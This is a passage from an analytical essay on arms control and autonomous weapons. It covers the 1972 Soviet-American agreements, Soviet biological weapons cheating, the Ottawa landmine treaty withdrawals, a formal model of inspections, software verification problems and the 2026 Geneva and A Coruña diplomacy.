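The Nixon administration was in roughly this position when it negotiated with the Soviet Union from 1969 to 1972. The Soviet Union was adding about 200 intercontinental missiles a year. The United States had stopped at 1,054, and Congress, tired of the Vietnam War, was unlikely to pay for many more. Support in Congress for missile defence was also falling, and in August 1969 the Senate split evenly over whether to stop the programme.

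Soviet leaders, however, worried about American missile defence technology. In May 1972 the two governments signed a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted each side's defences to two sites. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, defended the freeze by pointing out that it stopped Soviet construction at a time when the United States was not building any launchers.

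Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses the 1972 treaty to show that governments can pursue disarmament, stability and advantage in the same negotiation. A government can gain advantage by freezing a weapon that its rival builds faster, but the Americans needed something to trade for such a freeze. If one more senator had voted to stop missile defence, their position would have been weaker. Accountability therefore gave Nixon a reason to negotiate but nearly took away missile defence, the best thing he had to trade. In talks with China, the United States might offer looser export controls on advanced chips, though many in Washington would think that too large a concession.

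### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The best-known case of a closed state cheating on an arms agreement with an open one is the Soviet biological weapons programme. Nixon gave up American biological weapons unilaterally in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons for all its members but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union enlarged its programme after signing it.

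Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded around 1973 that looked like a civilian drug company. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the United States suspected a violation but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the work only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

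Biological weapons work is easy to hide because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, according to a War on the Rocks article. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, which the article also attributes to ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial secrets and export controls.

An American attempt at the same deception would probably have failed sooner. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. The government called the work defensive, but some officials thought the bomb broke the convention. Although these projects were far smaller than Biopreparat, reporters exposed them within about four years.

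So for nearly two decades q was close to 1 for the United States, as critics of arms control would expect. Signing the convention was probably still sensible, because the United States had already decided that it didn't want the weapons and so gave up very little. The Soviet Union never used its own against the West, although the loss could have been terrible if it had. American generals do want autonomous weapons, so the United States would lose far more by giving them up for a treaty that the other side secretly broke.

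Openness also reassured the Soviet side less than the model assumes. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues took for granted that the Americans were cheating too. People who work in a closed system may believe that another government can also keep such a secret.

Detecting a violation is also useless if nobody acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that the United States hesitates to call out violations for fear of harming negotiations, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles partly supports this. According to American intelligence, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in 2008. The United States publicly accused it only in 2014, but it did leave the treaty in 2019. For a democracy that hesitates like this,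 q is better read as the chance that cheating goes unanswered, which is higher than the chance that it goes undetected.

### A treaty that Russia never joined

Five European democracies recently left a restraint agreement that nobody had secretly broken. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel landmines. Most European countries joined it, but Russia, China and the United States did not. After Russia laid huge minefields in Ukraine, the parliaments of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland voted by large margins in 2025 to leave. Finland's vote was 157 to 18. The three Baltic states were out by the end of December 2025, and Finland and Poland by February 2026.

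Finland gave up its mines under the mine ban treaty without any matching promise from Russia, so between the two countries the treaty had always been a unilateral restraint. That was tolerable while an invasion seemed remote. When the danger grew, going without mines became riskier, and the treaty provided nothing to offset that risk.

These democracies withdrew from the treaty rather than violating it. They debated, voted and gave the required six months' notice. Elected legislators removed the restriction within months, so accountability to the public didn't hold them back. This is strong evidence against the idea that voters keep democracies disarmed while enemies arm, but mines are familiar weapons, and frightened voters may feel differently about machines that choose their targets.

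The treaty still has broad support. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), 159 states voted for a resolution promoting it, 19 abstained, and only Russia voted against.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid Finland's problem by taking effect only once named rivals have joined. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 has such a rule, and it has never entered into force because several of the named states have not ratified it. The rule protects a democracy from being bound alone, but it gives every rival a veto. Making withdrawal easy would protect a democracy with fewer drawbacks, but the protection could fail in wartime. Under the Ottawa treaty, for example, a country's withdrawal can't take effect while it is fighting a war. Ukraine tried to get around this in 2025 by announcing that it was suspending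 the treaty, which many lawyers think it had no right to do.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections are the obvious remedy for secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often refuse them. An agreement has to be transparent enough for one side to see that the other is complying, and secure enough that what inspectors learn does not give their own government a large military advantage. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns where its guards and fuel tanks are. No agreement can work if anything revealing enough to reassure one side would endanger the other.

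Their mathematical model gives a condition for agreements that rely on spies and satellites alone. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, such an agreement holds if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

A round of secret work produces the weapon with probability λ. If it fails, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race, and all of it can go to rewarding the state that might cheat. G is how much better off that state would be with the weapon than if it were caught, and k is the cost of the secret work.

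With invented values of 0.2 for λ, 10 for S, 30 for G and 1 for k, the temptation to cheat is 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. If satellites spot 90% of failed attempts, as they might with warships, the expected punishment is 9.2 and the agreement holds. If they spot none, the expected punishment is 2 and the state cheats. The agreement holds only if at least 37.5% of failed attempts are detected. Inspections could raise a low detection rate to that level, but they may expose the inspected state to attack.

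Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other countries wrongly concluded that Iraq still had much to hide, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general arms limit would have required because they might have revealed its weaknesses, while France refused to trust Germany without them. The period's most successful agreement limited battleships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside.

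Britain was a democracy, so closed states aren't the only ones that fear inspection, but they have more to lose from it. Much of what inspectors would find in the United States is already in budget documents and newspapers, whereas inspectors in China might learn things that no outsider knew. A democracy could therefore be more willing to accept inspections but have no partner willing to do the same.

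### Checking software

Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried different warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts how they did it by measuring neutrons, a test any trained expert could repeat. Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, find nothing comparable for AI. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, but its methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

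Autonomous weapons are particularly hard to restrain by agreement. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that how difficult an agreement is depends on how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses, and on how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. The harder the uses are to tell apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs. With autonomous weapons, inspectors would also have to tell piloted drones from autonomous ones, which may differ only in their software, and a drone's owner could change that software after an inspection.

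Reading the software would help, but it raises the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. Anyone who can study how a weapon recognises tanks can also work out how to disguise them. The inspected army would be revealing how to defeat its drones, and the other side would keep that knowledge if the agreement collapsed.

Software also narrows the gap between open and closed societies in how easily they can hide a violation. A secret American germ factory needed a building and staff, whereas a change of code may need only a few engineers with clearances. Legislators in most democracies would not learn promptly of a secret cyber weapon, so foreign governments can hardly count on the press to expose a forbidden update. In the model, q′ moves closer to q, which makes the rival less willing to sign.

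An agreement could instead limit things that outsiders can see. It might cap the number of large armed drones, or ban fixed border guns that fire at people automatically. Such limits would be fairly easy to check but would not cover the small drones that matter most in Ukraine.

Another approach is to check how armies use the weapons. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies store a record of every attack, including the sensor images and the operator's command, and give an international body a short code computed from each record. The code reveals nothing about the attack, but if someone later alleged a violation, the accused state could open the record and the code would show whether anyone had changed it. A state could still leave an attack out, or have an operator approve one without reviewing it. The scheme also works only once fighting has begun, so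 a democracy that feared a surprise would want its own autonomous weapons in reserve. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for binding limits, and that governments could begin with confidence-building measures, such as sharing more about their military AI research.

### Geneva and A Coruña

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

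The conference instead told a group of government experts to draw up an "instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the draft at about two in the morning on the last night promised to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for new rules, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports the final wording and calls the agreement softened.

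The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", and a mandate to draft a text is progress after more than a decade of discussion. But the mandate imposes no limits, and Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028. Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty elsewhere, as they did with landmines. They would probably get one faster, but without the countries that build the most advanced weapons.

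Governments at an earlier meeting were asked for much less, and the two largest military powers still refused. In February 2026 officials from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, for a summit on responsible military AI. Thirty-five of the countries, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, endorsed a non-binding declaration of 20 principles, such as human responsibility for the use of AI weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. The United States and China did not, although both had endorsed a vaguer call to action at the first such summit in 2023. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. The declaration required so little that the risk of secret cheating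 can hardly explain the refusals.

### Do democracies and autocracies divide over a ban?

Each year since 2023, more than 150 states have voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The table shows some of the states that did not.

| Year | Voted against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (committee vote) | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia and others |
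| 2024 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | China, Estonia, India, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Ukraine and six others |
| 2025 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |

The 2023 figures come from the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), the 2024 figures from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), and the 2025 figures from the United Nations.

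Autocracies are over-represented among the opponents, but both sides include democracies and autocracies. The United States and Israel voted with Russia and North Korea in 2025. Cuba, Kazakhstan and Venezuela joined Austria, Ireland and Switzerland in sponsoring that year's resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The seven countries that led the push in Geneva are all democracies, so democracies could be described as leading the campaign for a ban as easily as helping to block it. These votes are not binding, and some governments may have supported the resolution because it required nothing of them.

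Having the weapons, or wanting them badly, explains more of the reluctance. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) observes that the reluctant states are those with the technology. Fear of a neighbour explains some of the rest, since six of the abstainers in 2024 were Ukraine and other eastern European countries worried about Russia. Neither explanation fits every state. France, Germany and Italy have large arms industries, yet unlike Britain they joined a call in October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report.

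China's position is harder to classify. It abstained all three times, and it has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. But in a 2022 paper it said the weapons it would prohibit must, among other things, be impossible to stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up almost nothing under the ban.

A change of government can matter more than a country's regime type. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. The American delegation said the 2025 text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. It did not say that rivals would cheat or that democracies would be slower.

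American opposition to binding rules is therefore hard to reconcile with a sincere belief in the handicap claim. Officials who expected public accountability to keep the United States behind for years should want limits on its rivals more than anyone. If they were sure the rivals would cheat, they should instead be pressing for better verification. Opposing binding rules makes more sense for a government that expects to win the race, and the Pentagon's own AI strategy describes the United States as the leader.
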